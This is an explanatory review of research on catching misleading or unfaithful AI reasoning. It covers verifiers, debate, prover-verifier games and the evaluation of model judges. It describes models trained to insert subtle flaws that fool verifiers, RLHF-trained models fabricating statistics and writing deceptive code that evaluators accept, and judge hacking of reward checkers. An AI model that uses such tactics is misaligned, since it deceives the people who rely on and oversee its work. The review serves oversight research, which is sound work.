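# Detecting unfaithful or misleading reasoning in model outputs with verifiers, debate and cross-examination

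## What misleading and unfaithful reasoning are, and how detection is measured

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to write text in response to a prompt. Current models usually write out steps, cite evidence and explain a choice along with their answer. This written reasoning is the rationale. It includes the chain of thought, which is the working that many models produce before they answer, when a reader can see it. People rely on rationales when they cannot check an answer themselves. Developers rely on them too, because in some kinds of training one model judges another's work and that judgment becomes the reward.

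Research on catching bad rationales belongs largely to scalable oversight, a field that studies how a weaker supervisor could reliably check a stronger model. In most of its experiments, a judge, either a person or a model, reads some material and gives a verdict, which researchers score against the known correct answer, or ground truth. This limits much of the work to mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, although the methods would be most useful for questions that have no answer key.

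### Three different faults

The most familiar fault is misleading reasoning, which leads its reader to accept a wrong answer, whether or not the model intends it to. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give an example from a training run at Google DeepMind. During the day, a boss adds nine letters to a secretary's pile in numbered order, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 is done. The task is to find how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The model reasoned that any selection of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, that letter 9 would then arrive and be typed first, and that the answer was therefore 2⁷ = 128. A smaller model, acting as judge, called the reasoning sound, though its own summary put letter 9 last and so contradicted the solution. The correct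 answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon, so if *k* of letters 1 to 7 remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders.

A rationale can also leave out what produced the answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question includes a note that a professor favours C. A model that would otherwise have picked A picks C, then derives C from textbook facts and never mentions the note. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) defines faithfulness as whether a model accurately states the factors that influenced its output, and treats it as independent of whether the answer is right. By this definition, the rationale for C is unfaithful because it omits the note, even if C is correct.

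A model can also make a statement that it represents as false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's own belief, made so that the receiver will accept it. For example, a model lies if it affirms that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% when asked neutrally, but denies it when the prompt gives it a reason to. "Belief" here means only that the model answers consistently when asked the neutral question three times, plus two indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no one. A model that sincerely has the figure wrong is inaccurate but still honest. The benchmark relies on scenarios, such as press statements, in which a false sentence would plausibly deceive someone, and does not check for intent in each case.

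A check that catches one of these faults can miss the others. A model that is given the answer to a problem may write a proof that is valid in every line without disclosing where the answer came from, and a reader who checks the proof will rightly accept it as valid. The model's account in the letter puzzle was wrong, but it may still have been faithful and honest, since the model may have reached 128 by exactly the steps it wrote down and believed 128 was correct.

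Lies are also hard to detect because the text alone may not show whether a statement is a lie. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, when only one of them has it and is therefore lying. A model with a mistaken belief can also contradict that belief and happen to say something true. The paper counts this as a "knowing falsehood", although checking the statement against an answer key would not catch it.

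The choice of ground truth also matters for plain errors. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the judge rules only on the final answer, so a right answer reached by luck through invalid reasoning counts as correct. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that accepting the same answer is a checker error if the designer wants valid reasoning. One remedy is to have experts mark the flawed steps, as in *FindTheFlaws* (2025), but the location of an error there proved ambiguous even when both the correct and the flawed answer were available.

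### Verifiers, debates and questions

A verifier is a model that scores whether a solution is correct, and the prover is the model that writes the solution. Some verifiers give the whole solution one score, and others score each step. Gupta and Joshi use "verifier" more broadly to include programs that match a final answer against a key or run code against tests. These programs tend to err by rejecting right answers, while models tend to err by accepting wrong ones. In one comparison on math problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. There are exceptions, such as a trained scoring model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

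In a debate, two models argue against each other before a judge. The hope is that an opponent will point out the flaw, so the judge only has to settle the disputed point. In some versions, the organisers assign the debaters opposite answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer instead writes a solution and a critic declares whether it agrees. More generally, a critic is a model that looks for flaws in another model's answer and reports them. It can also work without a debate, with a single answer, critique and verdict.

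Debate gives the judge both a capable model's explanation of the problem and an opponent's reply, and either might improve the verdict. Researchers separate the two effects by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer without an opponent. A consultant assigned an answer may have to defend one it would never have endorsed, and Elasky and colleagues warn that this makes consultancy artificially weak. They use open consultancy, where the model writes its own solution and then defends it. If debate improves on open consultancy, that is better evidence that having an opponent helps.

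Cross-examination means asking further questions about a claim to expose contradictions or shifting definitions. The questioner can be an opposing debater, the judge or a researcher, and the neutral questions in the benchmark of Ren and colleagues are a simple case. Unlike a verifier, a questioner needs access to the model to get more answers. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss an even more direct form, asking a model whether it has just lied. They worry that it is hard to know whether such questioning works, because testing it requires transcripts that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A prompt that seems to make a model lie may only have changed its belief or led it to play a part.

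### How training can reward persuasion

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train a language model after it has learned from text. People rate the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the language model is then trained to score highly on those predictions. Developers want correct answers, but the ratings come from people with limited time, who approve of an argument that looks right to them whether or not it is.

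Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of RLHF on human judges. In one task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, from the APPS dataset, it wrote a short program. For the reading task, they tried a task-specific reward model trained on judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, after a pilot in which evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Then 35 evaluators with three minutes per question, and 10 students with ten minutes per program, judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

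After training, evaluator approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also accepted a larger share of wrong answers. Wen and colleagues computed this share, the false positive rate, only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on reading with the task-specific reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% on reading with the general one, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programming. The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% that the paper reports are therefore percentage points. The trained model fabricated statistics that evaluators found authoritative, and wrote tangled programs that were wrong but passed every test the evaluators thought of. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the false positive rate rose far less.

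How much of this carries over to ordinary RLHF is in dispute. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the training. They found that the software cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the reading examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model never received the story. With the full story, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy in the one setting they reran rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer climbed while accuracy fell. The second change also appeared when they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, so the full stories alone don't explain it. They did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied, in the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that truncation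 is common in popular training software and that withholding the passage imitates a human with no time to read it. The human false positive rates are still valid measurements of how these particular outputs affected readers, but they are probably too high as an estimate of what a careful developer's training would do.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate support for the general direction. RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language studied, such as empty rhetoric and unverified claims. However, that experiment counted features of wording, not wrong answers that people accepted.

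None of this establishes that the model intended to mislead. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour "unintended", meaning unintended by the developers. They did not measure what the model took to be true, and a model that lacked the relevant part of the story can hardly have known that its answer was false. They also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The method had detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed code with almost perfect accuracy, but here it did little better than chance. Either the probe was too weak, or there was no internal sign of dishonesty to find. Smith and colleagues distinguish deceiving as a trained reflex from deceiving because of what the audience will come to believe. To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary the model's beliefs about its audience and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

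### Counting a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge reviews 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. It accepts 54 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, so it correctly rejects 24. Its accuracy is (54 + 24) / 100 = 78%, but its false positive rate is 16 / 40 = 40%. Accuracy hides this because most of the answers are right, and a judge that tends to accept answers will judge most of those correctly.

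Two other measures give less credit for that habit. Macro-F1 computes a score for each class of answer and takes the plain average, so the smaller class counts as much as the larger. The score for a class is twice the number of correct verdicts on it, divided by that same number plus all the errors:

- right answers: 2·54 / (2·54 + 16 + 6) = 0.83
- wrong answers: 2·24 / (2·24 + 16 + 6) = 0.69

The average is 0.76. The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth, and uses all four counts at once:

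(54·24 − 16·6) / √(70·60·40·30) = 1200 / 2245 = 0.53

The numbers under the square root are the total accepted, total right, total wrong and total rejected. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because consultancy makes judges more likely to agree, and accuracy would favour a judge that defaults to one verdict. Kenton and colleagues chose the Matthews correlation for a similar reason, and because it falls when a judge becomes either too lenient or too harsh.

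Neither measure replaces the false positive rate, as a comparison of three judges on the same 100 answers makes plain.

| Judge | Right accepted (of 60) | Wrong accepted (of 40) | Accuracy | False positive rate | Macro-F1 | Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (the example) | 54 | 16 | 78% | 40% | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Strict | 44 | 6 | 78% | 15% | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Accepts everything | 60 | 40 | 60% | 100% | 0.38 | 0 (by convention) |

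The lenient and strict judges have the same accuracy and nearly the same scores on the two summary measures, but the lenient judge accepts wrong answers at almost three times the rate of the strict one. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of answers that are right. If the model improves until 90 of its 100 answers are right, the lenient judge's accuracy is 87%, even though it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

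The difference matters most when verdicts are used as rewards. The lenient judge would give 16 of its 70 rewards to wrong answers, and the strict one 6 of its 50. Elasky and colleagues argue that a false positive teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false negative only withholds reward from a good answer.

That argument holds much more strongly for some false positives than for others. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that if errors fall at random, learning depends on the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. That difference is 0.50 for the lenient judge and 0.58 for the strict one, so a model would learn from either. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both error rates in training and concluded that its results do not establish that avoiding one kind of error is generally better than avoiding the other. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*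 (2026), which used test suites with naturally occurring gaps, training did not amplify the wrong programs that passed the tests.

However, a model can learn to trigger some of a checker's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Exploiting a judge's systematic errors to win approval is called judge hacking. A persuasive style of argument is a plausible trigger of this kind, since a model can use it on any question, including those it cannot answer.

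## Training a small verifier against a prover that tries to fool it

Judge hacking is especially a risk when the judge never changes during training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model against a fixed, flawed verifier. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true quality of the model's explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One possible remedy is to collect the answers that fool the judge, retrain the judge on them, and repeat.

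In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a small verifier against a much larger prover on school mathematics. Half the time, the prover earned its reward by writing wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They also wanted to know whether solutions that a small model can check are easier for people to check, a property they call legibility.

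### Where the game came from

The verifier dates back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The researchers collected GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 school word problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. For every training problem, they sampled 100 solutions from a language model, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. At test time, the verifier scored 100 new solutions to each problem and they kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N. Accuracy rose about as much as it would have with a model 30 times larger.

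However, accuracy began to fall when Cobbe and colleagues sampled more than 400 solutions per problem. They suggest that a wider search eventually finds wrong solutions that fool the verifier. The model writing the solutions was not rewarded for fooling the verifier, and one that was would presumably find such solutions much faster.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which the prover has an incentive to mislead the verifier. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question and is rewarded for being right. The prover sends it a message and is rewarded when the verifier says yes, whether or not yes is correct. The outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, its best option is to send messages that carry no information, because any message that depended on the truth would help the verifier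 say no when no is correct. If the verifier commits first, it has to prepare for the most persuasive message a prover could find, so it does best to accept only evidence that nobody can produce for a false claim. The verifier also has to commit before it sees the particular problem. Otherwise the equilibrium can be a verifier that outputs the right answer to that problem and ignores the prover.

In one of Anil and colleagues' toy tasks, the verifier had to name the colour of a plus sign in a 10-by-10 image while looking at only part of it, and the prover sent coordinates. They then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still accepted no false claims, whereas one that had trained with a cooperative prover accepted them every time.

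### Completeness, soundness and the theorem

Kirchner and colleagues moved the game from yes-or-no questions to written solutions. Let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, for a solution *z* to a problem *x*. They ask for two properties:

- **Completeness:** for every problem *x*, the helpful prover's solution *h*(*x*) is correct and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem *x* and every prover *s* from the same family of models, if *s*(*x*) is wrong then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0.

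A useful verifier needs both completeness and soundness, because it could satisfy completeness alone by accepting everything, or soundness alone by rejecting everything. Soundness means a false positive rate of zero against opponents that search for false positives, which is much harder to achieve than a low rate on ordinary mistakes.

Their Theorem 1 states that the game is at a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if completeness and soundness hold. In this equilibrium, the verifier chooses its strategy knowing that the prover will respond in whatever way earns the prover most, and neither side can gain by changing strategy. Equilibrium implies soundness because the verifier makes no mistakes on the solutions it receives, so the sneaky prover's wrong solutions all score 0. If any other wrong solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover would gain by writing that one instead,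 and the game would not be at equilibrium.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, so it always gives the same solution to the same problem, and that every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution. A solution that fits the prover's role must always get a higher reward than one that does not, and among those that fit, a higher verifier score must bring a higher reward. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero error, which is demanding for a small model and close to what the experiment was meant to test.

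Real language models sample their answers at random and can represent only some functions, and Kirchner and colleagues say they have no guarantee of finding an equilibrium efficiently. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) prove that equilibria in the single-message game of Anil and colleagues can fail to match valid proofs once the restrictions on the players' strategies are relaxed. They class the OpenAI experiment under the same protocol. The theorem linking equilibria to valid proofs is a reason to try the training, but only experiments can show whether the training works.

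### One round of training

Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main runs the prover's pretraining used about 1,000 times as much compute as the verifier's. The researchers added 100,000 synthetic problems to GSM8K and split the combined set in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem.

Each round begins by training the verifier. The researchers sample solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, taking equal numbers of right and wrong ones from each. The verifier learns to score right solutions to a problem higher than wrong ones. As in the work of Cobbe and colleagues, "right" means only that the final answer matches the key.

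Then the verifier stays fixed while the prover trains by reinforcement learning. The prover is a single model that plays one of two roles, depending on the prompt. In the helpful role, it is prompted to solve the problem and explain the solution. In the sneaky role, it is also prompted to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing the flaw out.

The reward depends on the role, the final answer and the verifier's score for how convincing the solution is. The researchers normalise each score by subtracting the average for a batch of solutions written for the same problem in the same role, so +0.8 means that a solution scored 0.8 above the batch average. For any solution above the average, the reward is the normalised score multiplied by +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, and then by +1 for the helpful role or −1 for the sneaky role.

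| Role | Final answer | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Right | (+1) × (+1) × 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Helpful | Wrong | (−1) × (+1) × 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sneaky | Right | (+1) × (−1) × 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | (−1) × (−1) × 0.8 | +0.8 |

Any solution that scores at or below the average receives −1, regardless of the prover's role or whether the answer is correct. A helpful prover that writes a correct but unconvincing solution therefore gets a lower reward than the −0.8 it would get for the convincing wrong solution in the table. This breaks the theorem's condition that a solution fitting the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues chose the rule deliberately to prioritize convincing the verifier.

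They also tried a reward closer to the theorem, which equalled the verifier's score if the solution fitted the role and −2 if it did not, but it worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions diverged in style, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that a verifier trained on such examples learns to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of its mistakes. With the flat −1, the classifier could separate the two roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did no better than chance in the last round.

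In the main runs, the prover's turn ends when its sneaky wrong solutions score as high as its helpful right ones. The new solutions then join the verifier's training mixture, and both models return to their starting weights, so only the mixture carries over to the next round. A verifier in the fifth round has had no more training than one in the second, but it has trained on a wider range of misleading solutions.

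### What changed over the rounds

For comparison, the researchers trained the prover for correct final answers alone. It became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same question in several ways, and late in training were largely unintelligible. The researchers then gave solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one without a calculator or scratch paper. They collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors whose results they could not distinguish from chance.

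People checked solutions from the model trained only for correctness more slowly and less accurately than those from the starting model. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a short account of the same work, reports nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy fell most on questions that the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful. Some of the drop may be due to length, because a reader with 45 seconds may not finish a long solution.

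The helpful prover, by contrast, solved more problems over the rounds, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately, until they did about as well as on the starting model's solutions. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that its solutions became easier for people to judge, since it had only had to convince a small model and was never rewarded for being clear to people. The test has a narrow base because it left out problems on which a prover's 128 samples were all right or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round. Also, although the instructions asked contractors to assess the whole solution, the experiment defined correctness by the final answer, so a contractor who rejected a right answer because of a bad step would presumably have counted as mistaken.

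The researchers tested whether the verifiers had become harder to fool by training new provers only in the sneaky role, using three different rewards. Attacks generally needed more training steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers 100 times smaller than the prover. Verifiers 1,000 times smaller remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. These tests measure how much training particular methods need to find an exploit, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are far from covering every possible sneaky prover.

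The verifiers also got better at best-of-N selection. The researchers mixed equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the helpful prover, and the verifier's top choice was right more often in later rounds. The prover's improvement cannot explain this, because half of the solutions were wrong in every round.

The sneaky prover's errors became less obvious in later rounds. OpenAI gives the example of a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1 the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9, but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3 it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader has to check the question to see that the first one uses the wrong number. GPT-4's ratings of short portions of the solutions fit this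 pattern. In later rounds GPT-4 still rated the worst portion of a sneaky solution very low, but it rated the average portion higher, so the flaw had become more localised.

It is much less certain whether these later flaws also fooled more people. The paper's abstract reports that human accuracy on sneaky solutions decreased over training, but this result comes from an earlier pilot with 10 contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the training from learning or fatigue. Practice should have improved the contractors' accuracy, but fatigue could easily have reduced it. The main study randomised the order but tested only the helpful solutions.

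The verifier's size relative to the prover also mattered, though results varied little when it was between roughly 60 and 1,000 times smaller. With a verifier 10,000 times smaller, training became unstable and the prover wrote rambling nonsense, including an answer of "385 dollars" to the question about the father's age. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small model cannot check the work at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. They could not rule out that badly chosen training settings caused these results. If the pattern is real, the verifier must be smaller than the prover, but not too much smaller, and a developer would have to find the right size again for each new prover.

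### The accuracy cost

The helpful prover was easier to check than the correctness-only model but solved fewer problems. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that it solved about 60%, compared with 80% for the correctness-only model. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the gain from correctness-only training. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

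The trade-off between accuracy and readability may partly result from the design. The prover had to use one text both to work out the answer and to justify it, although a good way of finding an answer is often a poor way of presenting it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable proof. They also worried that rewarding how a model's chain of thought looks could teach the model to hide its intentions. The comparison is also not entirely fair to the correctness-only model, since they could have stopped training it earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to read.

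Kim and Lee built the two-model version. They train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work for a verifier. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong one in its sneaky role. Kim and Lee also relax the definition of completeness so that the verifier must accept the translator's proof when the answer is right, but the answer need not always be right. A version of the equilibrium theorem still holds.

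On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator's versions got 56.9%. Translation was almost certain to preserve accuracy, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. Kim and Lee's rerun of the older method reached only 22.3%, starting from a base model that scored 9.6%. This is a weak estimate of what the original method can do, because they used different models, prompts and training algorithms, showed the sneaky prover the correct answer, and stopped after four rounds, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. They add that the score may also be low because the prover in their rerun had no room to think before writing its proof.

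There is little evidence on whether the translations are easier to check. The solver and translator were Llama-2-7b-chat and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, both small and old even when the paper appeared, and nobody tested the results on people. Kim and Lee observe that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but that doesn't always make them clearer. One of their sample problems asks how many books a library lends in total if it lends 42 one day and three times as many the next. After the last round, the faithful translator works out 42 and 3 × 42 = 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same two steps and answers 126. To tell which answer is right, the verifier has to notice that the problem asks for a total and do the addition itself.

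"Faithful" is also used narrowly here, to mean that the translator kept the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and on those a perfectly faithful translator writes a tidy argument for a wrong answer, which only the verifier can catch. Under Young's definition, by contrast, a faithful rationale discloses what influenced the answer. The translator writes its proof after another model has settled the answer, so a reader who wants to know how the answer came about would have to look at the solver's original working.

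In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) address the accuracy cost differently, by keeping one model and adding a term to its reward. They remove the final answer from a rationale and ask GPT-4o mini to supply it, once with the question and once without. If the two answers agree, the rationale counts as sufficient. In a 3-billion-parameter model, training only for correctness lowered sufficiency on 17 of 40 reasoning tasks. Rewarding sufficiency as well raised it and left accuracy about the same. A model could exploit this reward by copying the question into its rationale, but sufficiency also rose on a stricter measure that removes such copies.

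This suggests that reasoning can be made readable without major trade-offs, but the reward is a weaker test than the OpenAI game. The checker is a strong model, and no prover is trained to fool it. A rationale can count as fully sufficient even when it leads clearly to a wrong answer, so the measure has no equivalent of soundness.

Evidence from existing models does not settle whether accuracy and legibility must conflict. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave much weaker models parts of the reasoning from 12 open models and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to be slightly less helpful (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and was also the third most accurate. On competition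 mathematics, weak models that checked the reasoning for errors also raised fewer false alarms when it came from the more helpful models. On graduate-level science questions, that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the weak checkers did not know the facts. The researchers did not test people either.

### Newer games of the same kind

Later work has mostly kept the sneaky role but moved from judging whole solutions to judging single steps, which makes verifiers more like critics that identify the specific flaw. Single steps are harder to label, because an answer key covers only final answers.

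*SPC* (2025) tests whether an altered step is really an error. A sneaky generator changes one step of a correct solution, and a language model then tries several times to finish the problem from the original step and from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error if the model succeeds in at least 75% of its attempts from the original step and in none from the altered one. This filter is strict, but it discards any error that the model sometimes corrects, and it could mislabel a valid step as an error if the model has trouble finishing the problem from there.

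*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a check that takes less compute. It compares each step with a reference solution by wording, nouns and numbers, and the sequence of its operations. The generator loses a point if its step is correct and gets nothing if the verifier catches the error, so it gains only by writing a wrong step that the verifier accepts. The check might mark a valid step that takes a different route from the reference as wrong, and the verifier would then learn to reject it.

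A sneaky model also has to produce errors that the verifier can learn from. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) reports that with reinforcement learning alone, in nearly half of the sneaky answers either the reasoning was correct and only the final answer had changed, or the text contained an obvious mistake or hint. When the sneaky model was instead trained against a model that tried to diagnose its errors, 92.6% of its answers had neither problem.

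Training the solver and verifier together can also fail when the solver is never told to fool the verifier. In *$V_1$* (2026), one model learns both to solve problems and to score pairs of its own solutions. If both solutions in a pair can be wrong, the model can earn the verification reward by writing empty or plainly wrong solutions, which are easy to reject. *$V_1$* prevents this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct solution. With this rule, joint training also improved the model's problem solving more than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

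## How a plausible explanation changes a model judge's verdict

The verifiers in these games trained on misleading solutions, but most model judges have had no such training. A developer gives a general-purpose model a question, an answer and often the reasoning behind it, and asks whether the answer is right. Showing the reasoning could help, because a judge that cannot solve the problem may still notice a bad step. It could also mislead the judge, because the reasoning presents a case for the answer even when the answer is wrong.

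### The same answer with different explanations

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 multimodal judges, models that read images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rated the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. Either "correct" rating counted as acceptance. The main set had 180 questions about medical scans, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 84 of them correctly and 96 incorrectly.

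The researchers kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the explanation. One question asked which country on a chart ended with the second-lowest GDP per capita, and the proposed answer was Ethiopia. Besides a condition with no explanation, there were five kinds of text:

- A plain explanation justified the answer after the fact. It pointed to the right-hand end of the chart, where Pakistan's line was lowest and Ethiopia's was just above it.
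- A chain of thought was the working that GPT-5.4 mini wrote as it answered. It made much the same points.
- A persuasive explanation rewrote the chain of thought using one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as compliments or appeals to shared values.
- A vacuous explanation said that careful study of the image led to a reasonable conclusion, without mentioning the countries or the answer.
- A mismatched explanation was a chain of thought taken from another question in the same field.

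Some verdicts would change whatever the explanation said, because any added text alters the prompt and the researchers also shuffled the order of the four ratings. Comparison with the vacuous condition shows how much of the effect comes from these changes and how much from the explanation's support for a particular answer.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
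| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% |

On average, plausible explanations lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, and deliberate persuasion had no more effect than a plain justification. Among the 41 techniques, those that produced more rhetorical text were no more effective. Even among wrong answers that judges called "definitely incorrect" when shown no explanation, they accepted 36 to 39% when shown a plausible one, but only 10% when shown the vacuous one.

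The vacuous text is an imperfect match for the others because human raters found it harder to read and it ends with only "moderate confidence". The results with it rule out the idea that any text at all makes judges more accepting, but a text as fluent as the others that merely asserted the answer might have had some effect. The mismatched text is as fluent as a real chain of thought, but it gives the judge an obvious reason for suspicion. When it was attached, judges rejected more than half of the right answers, although the image and the answer were unchanged.

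The effect also varied widely between models. The eight open models' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points in each plausible condition. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models and rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. All the proprietary judges ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so the study provides little evidence about how they would perform with more reasoning. When the researchers asked six open judges to reason before giving a verdict, plausible explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 without that step.

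### Discriminability and the decision criterion

A judge that accepts more wrong answers may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may tell them apart as well as before but require less evidence to accept an answer. Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, separates these two changes. It assumes that each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that the answer is right. These amounts form two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, with the curve for right answers centered at a higher value. The judge accepts any answer whose evidence exceeds a threshold.

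Discriminability, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in units of their spread. The decision criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, so a lower *c* means a more lenient judge. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of right answers accepted and *F* is the false positive rate. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, *z*(0.80) is 0.842 because 80% of the area under the curve lies to the left of that point.

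Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and explanations raise these figures to 90% and 45%:

- before: *d′* = 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37, and *c* = −½ (0.842 − 0.524) = −0.16
- after: *d′* = 1.282 + 0.126 = 1.41, and *c* = −½ (1.282 − 0.126) = −0.58

The judge separates right from wrong about as well as before, but it is much more lenient.

Cai and colleagues found a shift of this kind. The average criterion fell by 0.39 with plain and persuasive explanations and by 0.45 with chains of thought, and it moved towards acceptance in 12 of the 14 judges. Average discriminability rose by only 0.04 to 0.09, which was not distinguishable from no change. The uncertainty interval for plain explanations ran from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest change in either direction remains possible. Overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, so it would have been hard to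 tell from accuracy alone that judges were catching far fewer errors.

The two exceptions resisted for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter with every kind of text, including the vacuous one, so whether the text supported the answer seems to have made no difference. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, by 0.22 to 0.50 with plausible explanations and by 0.29 with the vacuous text, so much of the gain may have been unrelated to the content of the explanations.

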